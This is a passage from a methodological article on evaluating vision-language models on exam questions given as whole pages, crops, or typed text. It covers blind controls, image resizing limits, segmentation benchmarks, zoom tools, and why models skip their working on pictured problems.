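Finally, each condition needs the same number of runs, and that number must be large enough. When Dang and colleagues repeated a 210-question sample five times, o3 averaged 79.6 percent with a spread of about 4 points. Variation of this size hides small format effects. *VisTIRA* (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-4B did 1.07 points better on typed than on pictured versions of 814 mathematics problems, a net difference of about nine problems. On a 60-question exam, even a 10-point gain can occur by chance. Suppose nine answers change from wrong to right and three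 from right to wrong. If the format had no effect and each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 15 percent of the time.

### Include blind controls

Models may be able to answer many exam questions without seeing the figures. When Dang and colleagues removed the figures from the separated version of VMMU, five models still averaged 51.5 percent, about twice the score of random guessing. Gemini 3 Pro got 64 percent. The models mostly used subject knowledge or ruled out implausible options. An evaluator who didn't know this might wrongly attribute many correct answers to figure reading.

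How much the image helps also varies between models. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) found that adding the image back raised the scores of six open models by 16 to 45 points. A control run on one model therefore can't show how much the image helps the others.

MathVerse's text-only version is a partial control because it removes the diagram but keeps a description of it. Later evaluations often leave this version out. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation* (2026) excluded it to keep the evaluation strictly multimodal, and *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) also used only the five versions with images. Leaving it out makes sense for ranking vision-language models, but it removes the comparison that shows whether the models needed the diagram.

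The control has its own weakness, because a missing image is an unusual input for a model trained with images. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) found that, when given only text, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B matched its confidence to its accuracy less well than Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding language model. A low blind score might therefore partly reflect the model's difficulty with the missing image. *MathSight* (2025) used a text-only model built on the same language model as the vision-language model under test, which gives a second estimate of how well the questions can be answered from the text alone.

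The main results should include questions that a model can answer blind, with a separate analysis of the questions it can't. An evaluator who still wants to remove the blind-answerable questions should not rely on one correct answer, which may be luck. For MMMU-Pro, Yue and colleagues ran four language models ten times on each question and removed it only if at least three of the models were right more than half the time.

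### Decide beforehand what each difference will mean

Evaluators can explain almost any result afterwards. They can say the model had trouble reading if typed text helps, or trouble reasoning without the layout if it hurts. Writing down how each result will be interpreted before the test prevents them from choosing whichever explanation fits.

The VMMU results show why this matters. Dang and colleagues first posted the benchmark in August 2025 and later added newer models. Separating text from figures raised the average score in all three groups that they compared:

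| Group | Integrated | Separated | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six open models | 41.3 | 51.0 | 9.7 |
| Three closed models without extended thinking | 57.8 | 66.4 | 8.6 |
| Two closed models with extended thinking | 80.2 | 82.3 | 2.1 |

They suggest that providing the text separately lets models rely more on visual reasoning, with less distraction from words in the image. If that were the main reason, the gain should be smaller on questions that don't need the figure. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 16.7 points on those questions and 13.4 on the rest, and GPT-4.1 gained 10.6 and 9.0. Only 185 questions didn't need the figure, but easier access to the text explains these two models' results better.

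Extended thinking may also matter less than it appears to from the averages. Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested without extended thinking, gained 2.4 points, about the same as o3. Among the open models, the gains ranged from 0.6 points for Qwen2.5-VL-72B to 17.3 for Mistral Medium 3. Perhaps models that already read the integrated images well had less to gain, whether or not they used extended thinking.

A useful plan includes the comparison, the expected direction, the smallest difference that would matter and a result that would count against the explanation. For example, a plan could read, "We will attribute the gain to resolution if enlarging the crop raises the score by at least five points, mostly on questions with small print, but not if questions with large print gain as much."

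### A protocol for a ten-page exam

Suppose an earth science exam has ten illustrated pages with six questions each. One of the sixty questions is question 7 from the earlier example, in which the model has to read two temperature curves and ignore the nearby graph that belongs to question 10. The evaluator tests all sixty under eight conditions. In the table, question 7 stands for whichever question is being tested.

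| Condition | What the model gets | What the difference from the row above isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Whole page, answer everything | Page image and a request for all six answers | Starting point |
| Whole page, answer question 7 only | The same image and a request for one answer | Answering several questions in one response |
| Whole page with question 7 outlined | The same image with a line around the question and its graph | Finding the question and the right graph |
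| Crop at the page's effective resolution | Question 7 cut from the page after shrinking | Ignoring the rest of the page |
| Crop enlarged | The same area cut from the original scan | Seeing fine detail |
| Typed text with figure | Checked transcription and the graph at the same scale as in the enlarged crop | Transcribing the text and separating it from the figure |
| Typed text with figure and description | The same, plus a verified description of the graph | Reading the figure |
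| Typed text with description only | The same without the graph | What the image still adds, or how much it distracts |

If the model uses the graph from question 10, it should fail on the plain page and succeed once the outline shows which graph to use. If it swaps the August and February curves, it may fail in every condition up to and including typed text with the figure, then succeed when the description gives the temperatures. If it still fails with a correct description, it probably has trouble with the oceanography or with reporting the right option.

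From the second condition onwards, the prompt should always ask for question 7 by its number, even when the image shows only that question, so that the wording doesn't change along with the image. The outline around the question must not cover any labels, and it should have two parts if the question's graph is in another column.

The enlarged crop has to come from the original scan, because stretching the small crop can't restore lost detail. Stretching is still a useful extra condition, because it gives the model more visual tokens for the same picture. If the stretched crop helps as much as the enlarged crop from the original scan, the model had enough detail but needed more tokens to process it.

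The description of the graph is an oracle input, which means it gives the model correct intermediate information that the model would otherwise have to extract itself. It should give the temperature at each depth but not say that the August water is strongly layered, because drawing that conclusion is part of the reasoning. People who know the subject should check the description against the graph and try to answer the question from the description alone.

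In the last condition, a drop in the score suggests that the description left something out or that the picture helps the model in some other way. A rise suggests that the picture distracts the model, even when the correct values are available.

The first condition takes ten requests per run and each of the other seven takes sixty, so one run takes 430 requests and five runs take 2,150. A blind control with typed text and no figure adds sixty requests per run.

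A short trial should come first, to check that scores can change enough between conditions to show an effect. In *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026), ten models averaged 95.3 percent on 1,000 mathematics problems shown as images. Gemma 4 26B reached 98.1 percent, so typed text could raise its score by at most 1.9 points, however much reading might matter on harder material. Models that score near chance are also unsuitable, as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed on the Korean exam.

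### The whole exam as typed text

Neither the usual three conditions nor the eight steps above present many questions as typed text in a single prompt.

Moving from a page to a crop changes the number of questions as well as the layout. A model may do worse on a full page because it can't follow the column layout. It may also reason less about each of six answers, mix up details from different questions or lose track of the numbering, and these three problems can occur even with perfectly typed text.

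The missing score could change what the 18-point gain from cropping means in the earlier invented example:

| | Many questions together | One question at a time | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 40 | 58 | 18 |
| Typed text, first possibility | 70 | 72 | 2 |
| Typed text, second possibility | 54 | 72 | 18 |

If the model scores 70 percent when given many typed questions at once, handling them together barely lowers its accuracy, so the trouble with whole pages is probably visual. If it scores 54 percent, its accuracy falls as much as it does with whole pages, even without any page layout. Better software for finding the questions would then not be enough, because the model would also need to receive them one at a time.

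The evaluator should first type out one page at a time, so that each prompt contains the same six questions as the page image and the comparison is fair. Each figure should come directly after its question. The evaluator should then put all sixty questions in one prompt to test whether the loss grows with the length of the exam. Changing the order of the questions between runs would show whether the loss is greatest for those near the end.

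Two variations can narrow down the cause. In the first, the model gets the whole typed exam but has to answer only question 7, so it still has to ignore the other questions but no longer has to write many answers. In the second, all the figures come at the end instead of next to their questions, so the model has to match each figure to its question, but without having to read columns or small print.

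### When is a full factorial design worth its cost?

A sequence measures the effect of each change in only one setting. The exam protocol measures the effect of higher resolution on a single cropped question, but the effect might be larger on a crowded page, where the model needs fine detail to tell the questions apart. A full factorial design tests every combination of the chosen factors, so it can detect such interactions.

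The number of requests rises quickly as factors are added. Five factors with two settings each, such as one or many questions and typed or pictured text, give 32 combinations. At sixty requests per combination, five runs would take 9,600 requests. Some combinations are also impossible, since typed text can't have a low resolution. Interactions are harder to measure than simple differences, because an interaction compares two differences and so includes the random error of four scores instead of two. If the scores vary by similar amounts, measuring an interaction with the same precision takes about twice as many questions. Sixty questions are probably too few to measure any but the largest interactions.

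The full design is worth this effort when a decision depends on how the difficulties combine. A company might need to know whether to invest in sharper scans, better segmentation or both, and either improvement alone could achieve little if each helps only when the other is present. The full design is also worth considering when the aim is to divide the score gap between causes, because each cause's share can depend on the order of the steps.

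The kind of question can be one of the factors. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) compared typed text with pictured text and found that Ovis2.5-9B lost 1.0 point on perception questions, 9.4 on reasoning questions and 15.7 on questions that needed knowledge as well as an image. An average over all questions would have hidden these differences. To include this factor, the evaluator needs enough questions of each kind but no extra requests.

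A sequence is enough when the question is about one particular change. A school that wants to know whether pupils get better answers by cropping their photos can compare whole pages with crops, without testing typed text. A sequence is also enough for a first search, because steps that barely change the score are less urgent to investigate, though a later difficulty may still hide a step's effect.

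For most exams, a reasonable compromise is to run the sequence first, then test all four combinations of the two factors that seem to matter most. The number of questions and the form of the text are a good default pair because the usual design already includes three of their four combinations.

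## Why is a whole page harder than a single question?

Cropping a question out of an exam page looks like a single change, but it makes at least five:

- Segmentation: the model no longer has to find the question and its figure.
- Resolution: the letters and lines usually reach the model larger.
- Competing material: the neighbouring questions and their figures disappear.
- Answers per reply: the model gives one answer instead of five or six.
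- Input length: the model often has fewer tokens to process.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the Korean exam doubled when Ga and Chang cropped the pages, and any of these changes could have contributed. Other experiments give a rough idea of how much some of them matter.

### How large the text is when it reaches the model

OpenAI still documents the resizing rule for GPT-4o, one of the models in the Korean study. Software first shrinks the image to fit within a square 2048 pixels on each side, then shrinks it again if the shorter side is longer than 768 pixels. One of the study's pages, at 3509 by 4963 pixels, becomes 1448 by 2048 after the first step and 768 by 1086 after the second. A crop of the study's average size, 2200 by 1400, ends up at 1206 by 768.

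The page therefore shrinks to 22 percent of its original scale and the crop to 55 percent. A Korean syllable that is 40 pixels tall in the scan would reach the model about 9 pixels tall on the page and 22 pixels tall in the crop. Both images use 1,105 tokens, so the crop has as many tokens for one question as the page has for all its questions. These figures assume that the resizing rule for developers' requests applied to the study's images, since a chat app may resize images differently.

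Other models have different limits. The table applies each provider's current rules to the same two files:

| Model and setting | Page arrives as | Crop arrives as | Letter height, crop ÷ page | Tokens for page | Tokens for crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 768 × 1086 | 1206 × 768 | 2.5 | 1,105 | 1,105 |
| Claude before 4.7 | 924 × 1307 | 1372 × 873 | 2.4 | 1,551 | 1,568 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 1623 × 2296 | 2200 × 1400 | 2.2 | 4,756 | 3,950 |
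| GPT-6 Astra, "high" detail | about 1334 × 1888 | about 1984 × 1262 | 2.4 | about 3,000 | about 3,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 3509 × 4963 | 2200 × 1400 | 1.0 | 20,592 | 3,644 |
| Gemini 3 and 4, default | – | – | about 2.4 | about 1,120 | about 1,120 |

The Claude figures follow from the limits in Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, which are 2,576 pixels on the longer side and 4,784 tokens for newer models, and 1,568 of each for older ones. By default, GPT-6 Astra takes images at full size, and OpenAI rejects any that need more than 30,000 patches. Google's *Media resolution* gives token counts, up to about 2,240 per image, instead of pixel sizes, so the Gemini ratio assumes that the tokens cover the image evenly.

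On Astra's default setting, cropping doesn't enlarge the text, but the whole page uses almost six times as many tokens as the crop. On Gemini 4, the page and the crop use the same number of tokens, and the text is larger in the crop. Comparing how much the two models gain from cropping would therefore mean comparing the effects of two different changes.

Resolution alone probably doesn't explain a gain as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 28 percentage points. An average crop is about 480 pixels wide on GPT-4o's version of the page, compared with 1,206 as a separate image. *Res-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested similar sizes by shrinking the images for 1,200 questions to twelve fixed lengths. GPT-4o's score rose from 51.0 percent with images 448 pixels long to 56.0 percent at 1,232 pixels, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose from 57.1 to 60.3 percent. These gains are averages over many kinds of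 image, though, and low resolution may reduce accuracy more on dense exam print.

*ReadBench* (Clavié and Brand, 2025) also found little variation in performance when the resolution of text images changed from 72 to 300 pixels per inch. This was tested only on Gemini 2.0 Flash, with English text in 12-point type, which is nominally 12 pixels tall even at the lowest resolution. Korean syllables at 9 pixels are smaller than that and have more strokes than English letters. OpenAI warns that its models may do worse on images of text in non-Latin alphabets such as Korean, and advises developers to enlarge small text.

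### How well models find the questions

Three benchmarks from 2026 test more directly whether models can separate a page into its parts. None includes results for the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

In *MathDoc*, Zhou, Tuo and colleagues (2026) selected 460 difficult images from about 30,000 photographs of high-school mathematics exams. The images contain 3,609 questions, many with handwriting over the print. A model gets the page and has to return the text of every question and the position of every figure. It also has to refuse any question that a stain, fold or the edge of the photograph has made unreadable.

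The text score is one minus the number of single-character corrections needed, divided by the length of the longer text. For figures, another model rates from 0 to 1 how much of the correct figure the returned area preserves. On the multiple-choice questions, which make up more than half of the set, three of the ten models scored as follows:

| Model | Text | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.85 | 0.59 |
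| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.10 |

All ten models did worse on figures than on text. On an earth science exam, a model that reads the text perfectly but misreads the graph will often get the question wrong.

The text score combines segmentation and transcription errors. A score of 0.82 could mean that the model found every question but got 18 percent of the characters wrong, or that it transcribed most questions perfectly and missed the rest. The comparison may also favour Qwen3-VL-30B, because a related model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, rated the figures and drafted the reference transcriptions, which experts then corrected.

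Zhou and colleagues also gave models 110 unreadable questions, first on the full page and then as single crops. Qwen3-VL-8B explicitly refused only two of them in both formats. Models refused more often on the crops, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the missing parts being easier to notice. But a model can silently skip one question on a page of eight, whereas a single crop calls for some reply. Zhou and colleagues count a change from silence to refusal as an improvement, so part of the gain may come from asking for one answer at a time.

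*MessToClean* (Tuo, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix segmentation with separate software. A detector finds the questions and figures on a photographed page, another program pairs them, and a vision-language model transcribes the questions and checks each one against its crop. This raised GPT-4o's figure score from 13.8 to 57.9 out of 100, but GPT-5's only from 64.9 to 65.4. Matching figures to questions was therefore a serious weakness of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, but GPT-5 already did it about as well as the detector. GPT-4o's text score rose by less than three points, to 41.5, so most of its trouble with the text remained.

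Tuo and colleagues also tested four other models, keeping the same software but replacing each crop with the whole page. Text scores fell by 7.2 points on average. This test comes closer to isolating the effect of segmentation than most comparisons because the chain of model calls stayed the same, though the crops may also have been sharper than the whole-page images.

The 7.2 points still overstate what cropping adds to ordinary whole-page transcription. Qwen3-VL-30B scored 86.1 when it just transcribed the page, 88.1 with the software and crops, and 78.6 with the software and whole pages. The other three models show the same pattern. Checking each question against a whole page evidently introduced errors, perhaps because the models compared a question with its neighbour. The software with crops added 1.6 to 3.0 points over plain transcription across the four models.

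*HG-Bench* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models locate answers without having to transcribe them. Models got 500 samples of handwritten school homework, averaging 1.8 pages each, and had to give the coordinates of a rectangle around each of the pupil's answers. A rectangle counts as correct if its overlap with the reference rectangle is at least half of the total area the two cover. The F1 score combines the share of answers found with the share of rectangles that were correct.

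Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored highest of the nine untrained systems, with 55.2 out of 100, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 50.9. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 16.8 and GPT-5.4 scored 14.9. Zhao and colleagues then trained a small open model, GLM-4.6V 9B, on about 10,000 similar samples, and its score rose from 34.2 to 75.0, so most models could probably learn to do this much better without becoming larger.

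Claude's low score may come partly from a mismatch in units. The prompt asked for coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1,000, but according to Anthropic's guide, Claude returns pixel positions in the resized image. If it did so here, a perfectly placed rectangle could count as a miss. Zhao and colleagues detected whether each model gave horizontal or vertical positions first, but that doesn't correct a difference in units.

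Using *HG-Bench* to explain exam scores also has a more basic problem. A model may answer question 7 correctly without being able to state where the question is on the page, just as a person can read a paragraph without knowing its distance from the margin in millimetres. The benchmark is better evidence about software that cuts pages into pieces than about models that only answer questions.

### What more pages do

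Clavié and Brand's main experiment compared typed passages with images of the same passages, while the questions themselves stayed as typed text. They tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 and reported small losses on short inputs and much larger ones over several pages. The table shows the change in score, in percent, when images replaced typed text:

| Model | Up to one page, all tasks | One page, BABILong only | Two to three pages | Eight or more pages |
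|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −1.5 | −7.9 | −8.6 | −7.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −5.0 | −11.6 | −11.5 | −5.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −2.3 | −7.1 | −26.9 | −23.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.4 | −8.6 | −30.6 | −20.7 |

For GPT-4o and Claude, most of the apparent effect of length comes from a change of task. Many of the short inputs were multiple-choice questions with only the answer options shown as images, while the longer inputs were passages in which the model had to find facts. BABILong, a set of such passages, includes one-page versions, and GPT-4o's and Claude's scores dropped about as much on those as on two or three pages. But the two Gemini models' scores dropped far more when the passage was longer than a page.

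The loss from reading images instead of typed text did not always grow steadily with length. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 24.3 percent on four to five pages but only 2.7 percent on six to seven. Clavié and Brand used at most 35 examples from each part of a benchmark, so the results for particular lengths are noisy. The loss can also shrink because a model's score on typed text falls as passages get longer, even if the model reads images no better.

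*Text, Pixels, or Both?* (Pottanigari, Kharaghani and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, two versions each of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. The models received either the full document or only the pages containing the evidence for an answer. The two document sets were a company's support articles, which average 5.7 pages, and longer public PDFs from the MMLongBench-Doc benchmark.

On documents of up to 50 pages, irrelevant pages hardly lowered accuracy. When the models got page images, their average accuracy was 70.8 percent with only the evidence pages and 69.8 percent with the full support articles. For the longer PDFs, the scores were 65.9 and 65.6 percent. Models from 2026 can apparently ignore a lot of unrelated material.

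But an exam page may be harder to handle than a long report. Pottanigari and colleagues typed out the question, so the model knew from the start what to look for. On an exam page it also has to find the question, and the surrounding material is more confusing. The sea temperature graph for question 10 is easier to mistake for the graph in question 7 than a page from an unrelated chapter would be. Even when the model was given only the evidence pages, it was given them whole, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of removing clutter within a page.

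Neither study tests the effect of the number of answers per reply, because the models answered single questions rather than whole exams. The second step of the ten-page protocol would measure that effect.

### When an image limit looks like a reading problem

Pottanigari and colleagues sent at most 50 page images per request because of provider limits. Longer documents therefore lost their later pages in the image condition, while the typed version remained complete. With these documents included, text seemed to overtake images as documents got longer.

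Their averages for GPT-5.4 make it possible to work out its scores on the 293 questions about PDFs of more than 50 pages:

| What GPT-5.4 got | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Full document, at most 50 images | 58 | 50 |
| Evidence pages only | 57 | 63 |

Text led by eight points with the full documents, but images led by six points on the same questions with only the evidence pages. GPT-5.4 could evidently use the page images it received, so the missing pages explain the reversal better than any weakness in reading long documents. Pottanigari and colleagues reach the same conclusion and restrict their main analysis to documents of 50 pages or fewer.

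A limit like this can also affect an exam benchmark if an evaluator sends every page in one request. OpenAI accepts up to 1,500 images per request. Anthropic accepts 600, or 100 for models with a smaller context window, but only 20 per message in its chat app. Above 20 images, Anthropic's API applies a stricter size limit, and Anthropic recommends keeping each image's width and height within 3,000 pixels. A request with 21 of the Korean study's page scans would therefore probably fail.

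Silent shrinking is harder to notice than a failed request, so two evaluators who send the same file at different settings may believe they ran the same test. Anthropic lets developers choose to get an error when an image is too large instead of having it shrunk. A benchmark report should state each image's original size and its size when it reached the model.

### Models that zoom in for themselves

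In all these comparisons, the evaluator decides what the model sees, but this is no longer true once the model has tools for handling images. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that its o3 model could crop, enlarge and rotate images while it reasoned. According to Anthropic's current guides, software can return zoomed images to Claude when Claude operates a computer. In the Korea Times test, Claude Opus 5.5 reported converting PDF pages into images.

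A model with a tool for zooming in on the scan might first get the page at 1623 by 2296 pixels, find question 7, and request that area from the original scan at 2200 by 1400 pixels. In the new image, the text is more than twice as tall and the neighbouring questions are gone. The whole-page score then depends much more on whether the model zooms in when it needs to and selects the right area than on how well it can read the first image.

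The cropping tool can also cause errors. A model may crop the graph for question 10 by mistake, or cut off the legend that shows which line is August and which February. Anthropic advises developers not to remove important visual context just to make text larger, and the same advice applies to a model that does its own cropping.

A zoom tool can make illegible print readable for the model only if it crops the original scan rather than the shrunken copy. Two evaluators could both report "zoom enabled" but have run different tests if their tools crop different images.

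Tool access also has to be the same for whole pages and crops. Suppose that the model in the earlier invented example now gets a zoom tool:

| | Whole pages | Single questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without tool | 40 | 58 | 18 |
| With tool | 56 | 62 | 6 |

The tool narrows the gap between whole pages and single questions from 18 points to 6. It also helps with single questions, where the model can use it to enlarge a small graph. If the evaluator used the tool only with whole pages, the scores would be 56 for whole pages and 58 for single questions, and the gap would look smaller than it is.

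Many models get a general programming tool instead of one that only crops. They can then use it to enhance an image, run text recognition software on it or do the arithmetic for a question. A rise from 40 to 56 percent would not show that the model overcame the page layout, because some of the gain might come from better calculation. The result is easier to interpret when the tool can only crop and enlarge.

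PDF files cause a similar problem even without tools. For several resolution settings, Google's guide lists the PDF's embedded text in addition to the tokens for each page image. A score from a PDF with embedded text therefore does not belong in the whole-page condition.

For these reasons, a report of a whole-page score should state which tools the model had, whether they worked on the original file, how many times the model could use them and how often it did. A log of the crops is even more useful because it shows whether the model chose the right question and figure. Evaluators should be careful when comparing questions where a model zoomed with those where it did not. A model probably zooms more often on difficult questions, so its accuracy could be lower on the questions where it zoomed even if zooming helps.

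## Why do models score differently when the same text is shown as an image?

Showing a model a single question as an image can lower its score, even when the image is sharp and contains no figure or neighbouring questions. Sun and colleagues tested whether misread words explain the drop, and found that they don't in the most dramatic case in their study. One model could copy out maths problems from images well enough to solve them, but usually got them wrong when it answered straight from the image.

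### Five ways to give a model the same question

The study used seven sets of questions. GSM8K has 1,319 school maths word problems, and MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. ARC covers school science, GPQA covers graduate-level science, and HumanEval consists of short programming tasks. None of these five sets needs figures, so the researchers drew the text in black on a white image of 1280 by 720 pixels. The other two sets, QASPER and SQuAD, contain questions about scientific papers and Wikipedia passages, and for these the models got images of real pages.

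Each model received the questions in up to five ways:

- Typed text: the question and the instructions arrive as characters.
- Image only: one image holds the question and the instructions, with no typed text at all.
- Image with typed instructions: the question is in the image, and the request to answer it is typed.
- One-pass transcription: the model gets the image and a typed request to copy out all the text and then solve the problem, in a single response.
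- Two-pass transcription: the model first only copies out the text. A second request then gives it this copy as typed text, without the image, and the model solves the problem from that.

The seven models, from 2024 and 2025, are OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and six smaller models with downloadable weights: three Qwen models from Alibaba, two InternVL models from Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Mistral's Pixtral-12B. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that each model solved. The last column comes from an additional run in which the researchers added "Please think step-by-step" to the image.

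| Model | Typed text | Image only | One pass | Two passes | Image, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 56.9 | 94.8 | 87.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 73.9 | 87.9 | 70.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.6 | 94.5 | 95.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 66.4 | 96.1 | 95.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 77.9 | 68.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 20.2 | 40.4 |
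| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 75.9 | 55.1 | 73.2 |

Qwen3-VL-8B scored 63 points lower when the problems were shown as images. When it first transcribed each image and then solved the problem from its transcription alone, it scored 94.8 percent, slightly more than with the original typed text. If the text had been illegible, the transcriptions would have contained wrong numbers and led to wrong answers, so illegible text can't be the main cause of the loss.

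The test doesn't rule out that a model reads more carefully when its only task is to copy the text. The two-pass score shows that Qwen3-VL-8B could read the problems, but not that it read them equally well while solving them.

A low two-pass score is much harder to interpret than a high one, which is evidence that the text was legible. GPT-5.2 did as well on images as on typed text, so it evidently read the images, yet solving its own transcriptions lowered its score by 28 points. It may have dropped something important while copying, or treated the copied problems differently. It had no general trouble with the two-pass procedure, since on ARC it scored 97.2 percent after two passes and 95.5 percent from images. Evaluators therefore shouldn't take a low two-pass score as evidence that the text was illegible.

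The table also shows that the effect varies across models. Only two of the seven models lost points on GSM8K when given the image alone. Three stayed within a point of their typed score, and the two weakest did slightly better with images.

### Answers without working

Sun and colleagues attribute the lower scores on images mainly to models skipping their working. Qwen3-VL-8B's responses to GSM8K problems averaged 617 characters when the problem was given as text and 32 when it was given as an image. One problem asks how fast a hiker must walk the last 6 miles of a 12-mile trail to average 4 miles per hour overall, after taking two hours to walk the first 6. Given the text, the model worked out that the whole hike may take three hours, which leaves one hour for the last 6 miles, and answered 6. Given the image, it wrote only "12" inside the required answer tags.

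Adding a request to think step by step to the image raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 30.7 to 87.0 percent, recovering most of what the model had lost when the text was shown as an image.

Pixtral-12B skipped the working even with typed text. It solved 3.8 percent of the typed problems, with responses averaging 115 characters, but 73.2 percent of the pictured ones when the image included an instruction to show steps. Its typed score is therefore almost no guide to its mathematical ability. The instruction to put only the final answer inside the tags may have led some models to write nothing else. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 19.5 percent on typed GSM8K problems. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025), which asked for step-by-step reasoning, reports 84.4 percent for the same model on typed problems from GSM-Symbolic, a set of variations on GSM8K.

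Where the instructions appear can affect scores as much as whether the question is shown as text or as an image. Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 94.9 percent of the problems when the instructions were in the image, but 4.5 percent when they were given as text alongside it. The problem was an image both times, so trouble reading it can't explain the 90-point drop.

Short answers explain the loss of one of the two models that lost points on GSM8K, but InternVL3-8B fits this explanation less well. It lost 35 points when the problems were shown as images, although its responses were slightly longer than for typed problems, at 142 words against 131. It could read the problems, since it reached 87.9 percent after two passes. On MMLU it often copied out the image before answering, and it may have filled some of its GSM8K responses with text other than useful working. Response length is therefore only a rough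 measure of reasoning, as the researchers acknowledge.

On MMLU, InternVL3-8B's responses averaged 5 words with typed text and 122 with images. Part of this difference may come from the instructions. In the published example, the typed version includes an instruction to respond with just the letter of the correct option, and the image version does not. The published GSM8K example has the same wording in both versions, so GSM8K is the cleaner comparison.

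When a model scores higher on typed exam questions than on images of them, the gain may not come from reading the text more accurately. The model may instead write out more of its working when the questions are typed. Evaluators can check this easily by asking for the working in every condition and recording the length of each response.

### Wrong answers and wrong words

Sun and colleagues sorted 5,245 wrong answers by type, using categories that GPT-5.2 proposed and human annotators reviewed and grouped. Calculation mistakes made up 11.1 percent of the errors with typed text and 16.7 percent with images, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors barely changed. The researchers concluded that images leave a model's knowledge and logic intact but suppress the working that would have caught arithmetic mistakes.

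These shares only weakly support that conclusion. GSM8K consists of calculations, so if models fail more GSM8K problems as images, the overall share of calculation errors will probably rise even if the mix of errors within each benchmark stays the same. When the researchers compared errors within the same model and benchmark, the difference in calculation errors was no longer statistically significant. A type of error can also become much more common while its share stays the same. Qwen3-VL-8B got about 85 GSM8K problems wrong as typed text and about 914 as images, so a type of error that made up 30 percent of both totals would have grown from about 25 cases to 274.

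The labels are also uncertain. On a sample of errors, the human annotators and GPT-5.2 agreed 75 percent of the time, and they disagreed most about whether an error was one of fact or reasoning.

Transcription errors predicted the scores poorly. Across models and benchmarks, the correlation between the share of words a model copied wrongly and its two-pass accuracy was only 0.16, and it was positive, so more copying errors went with slightly higher scores. But this figure mixes easy and hard benchmarks, which could mask a real effect. The error rate also counts all words equally, although one wrong digit can do more harm in a maths problem than ten errors in "a" or "the".

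In a more direct, question-by-question check, the researchers had two models transcribe 50 questions from each of three benchmarks, shown in a font that imitates handwriting. The models got between 0.9 and 6.1 percent of the words wrong. Wrong answers were not significantly linked to copying errors in any of the six tests, but with 50 questions per test, only a fairly strong link would have shown up.

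### Training models to show their working

If a model can both read the text and solve the problem, a little training should be enough to combine the two. Sun and colleagues took a model's correct solutions to typed problems, paired each with an image of the same problem, and fine-tuned the model on the pairs. After training on about 7,000 GSM8K problems, Qwen3-VL-8B solved 92.7 percent of the test problems shown as images, up from 30.7 percent, and its average response grew from 4 words to 110.

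The researchers had left the vision encoder unchanged, so it produced the same output for each image as before. This is strong evidence that the encoder had not lost the text. It doesn't prove that the language model alone caused the problem, because training only the vision encoder also raised the score, to 85.3 percent. Changing either part could apparently get the model to reason.

Training can narrow the gap by lowering the typed score without making the model much better at handling images, so a report of a closed gap needs to include both scores. When the researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B on MMLU, its gap on that benchmark shrank from 7.4 points to 0.5, but the image score rose only 0.7 points while the typed score fell 6.2.

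### Losses that remain when the answers are equally long

Models can also lose points on images even when they write as much as they do for typed text. *Seeing Isn't Enough* compares typed and pictured versions of MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, and asks for step-by-step reasoning in both. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 949 tokens for typed problems and 985 for pictured ones, yet its score fell from 75.5 to 70.9 percent.

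The comparison includes a version of the two-pass test, in which each model solves its own transcription. The total loss then splits into two parts:

typed − image = (typed − own transcription) + (own transcription − image)

The first part is the drop in score from replacing the original text with the model's copy. The second is the drop from working from the image instead of that copy.

| Model | Typed | Own transcription | Image | First part | Second part |
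|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.1 | 44.7 | 37.3 | 0.3 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9 | 52.9 | 39.9 | −2.1 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8 | 64.8 | 58.3 | −1.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5 | 76.4 | 70.9 | −0.9 | 5.5 |

All four models did about as well with their own transcriptions as with the original text, so nearly all of the loss is in the second part. The researchers call this a reasoning-access gap, meaning the model has read the problem but can't fully apply the reasoning it would use on typed text. As with GSM8K, the model might also just read less carefully when it isn't transcribing.

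In the same study, Qwen3-VL-8B had correctly transcribed 133 (92 percent) of the 144 pictured problems it got wrong, but this is weaker evidence about the cause of the errors than it looks. The model transcribed 97 percent of all the problems correctly, so most of its wrong answers would fall into this group whatever caused them. It also fails about 122 of the 500 problems when they are given as typed text.

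A better clue is that scores fell by 1.9 to 7.6 points when the models got the typed problem with its picture instead of the typed problem alone. They didn't need to read anything from the picture in this condition. The prompt introduced the typed problem as a description of the image, which may account for some of the drop.

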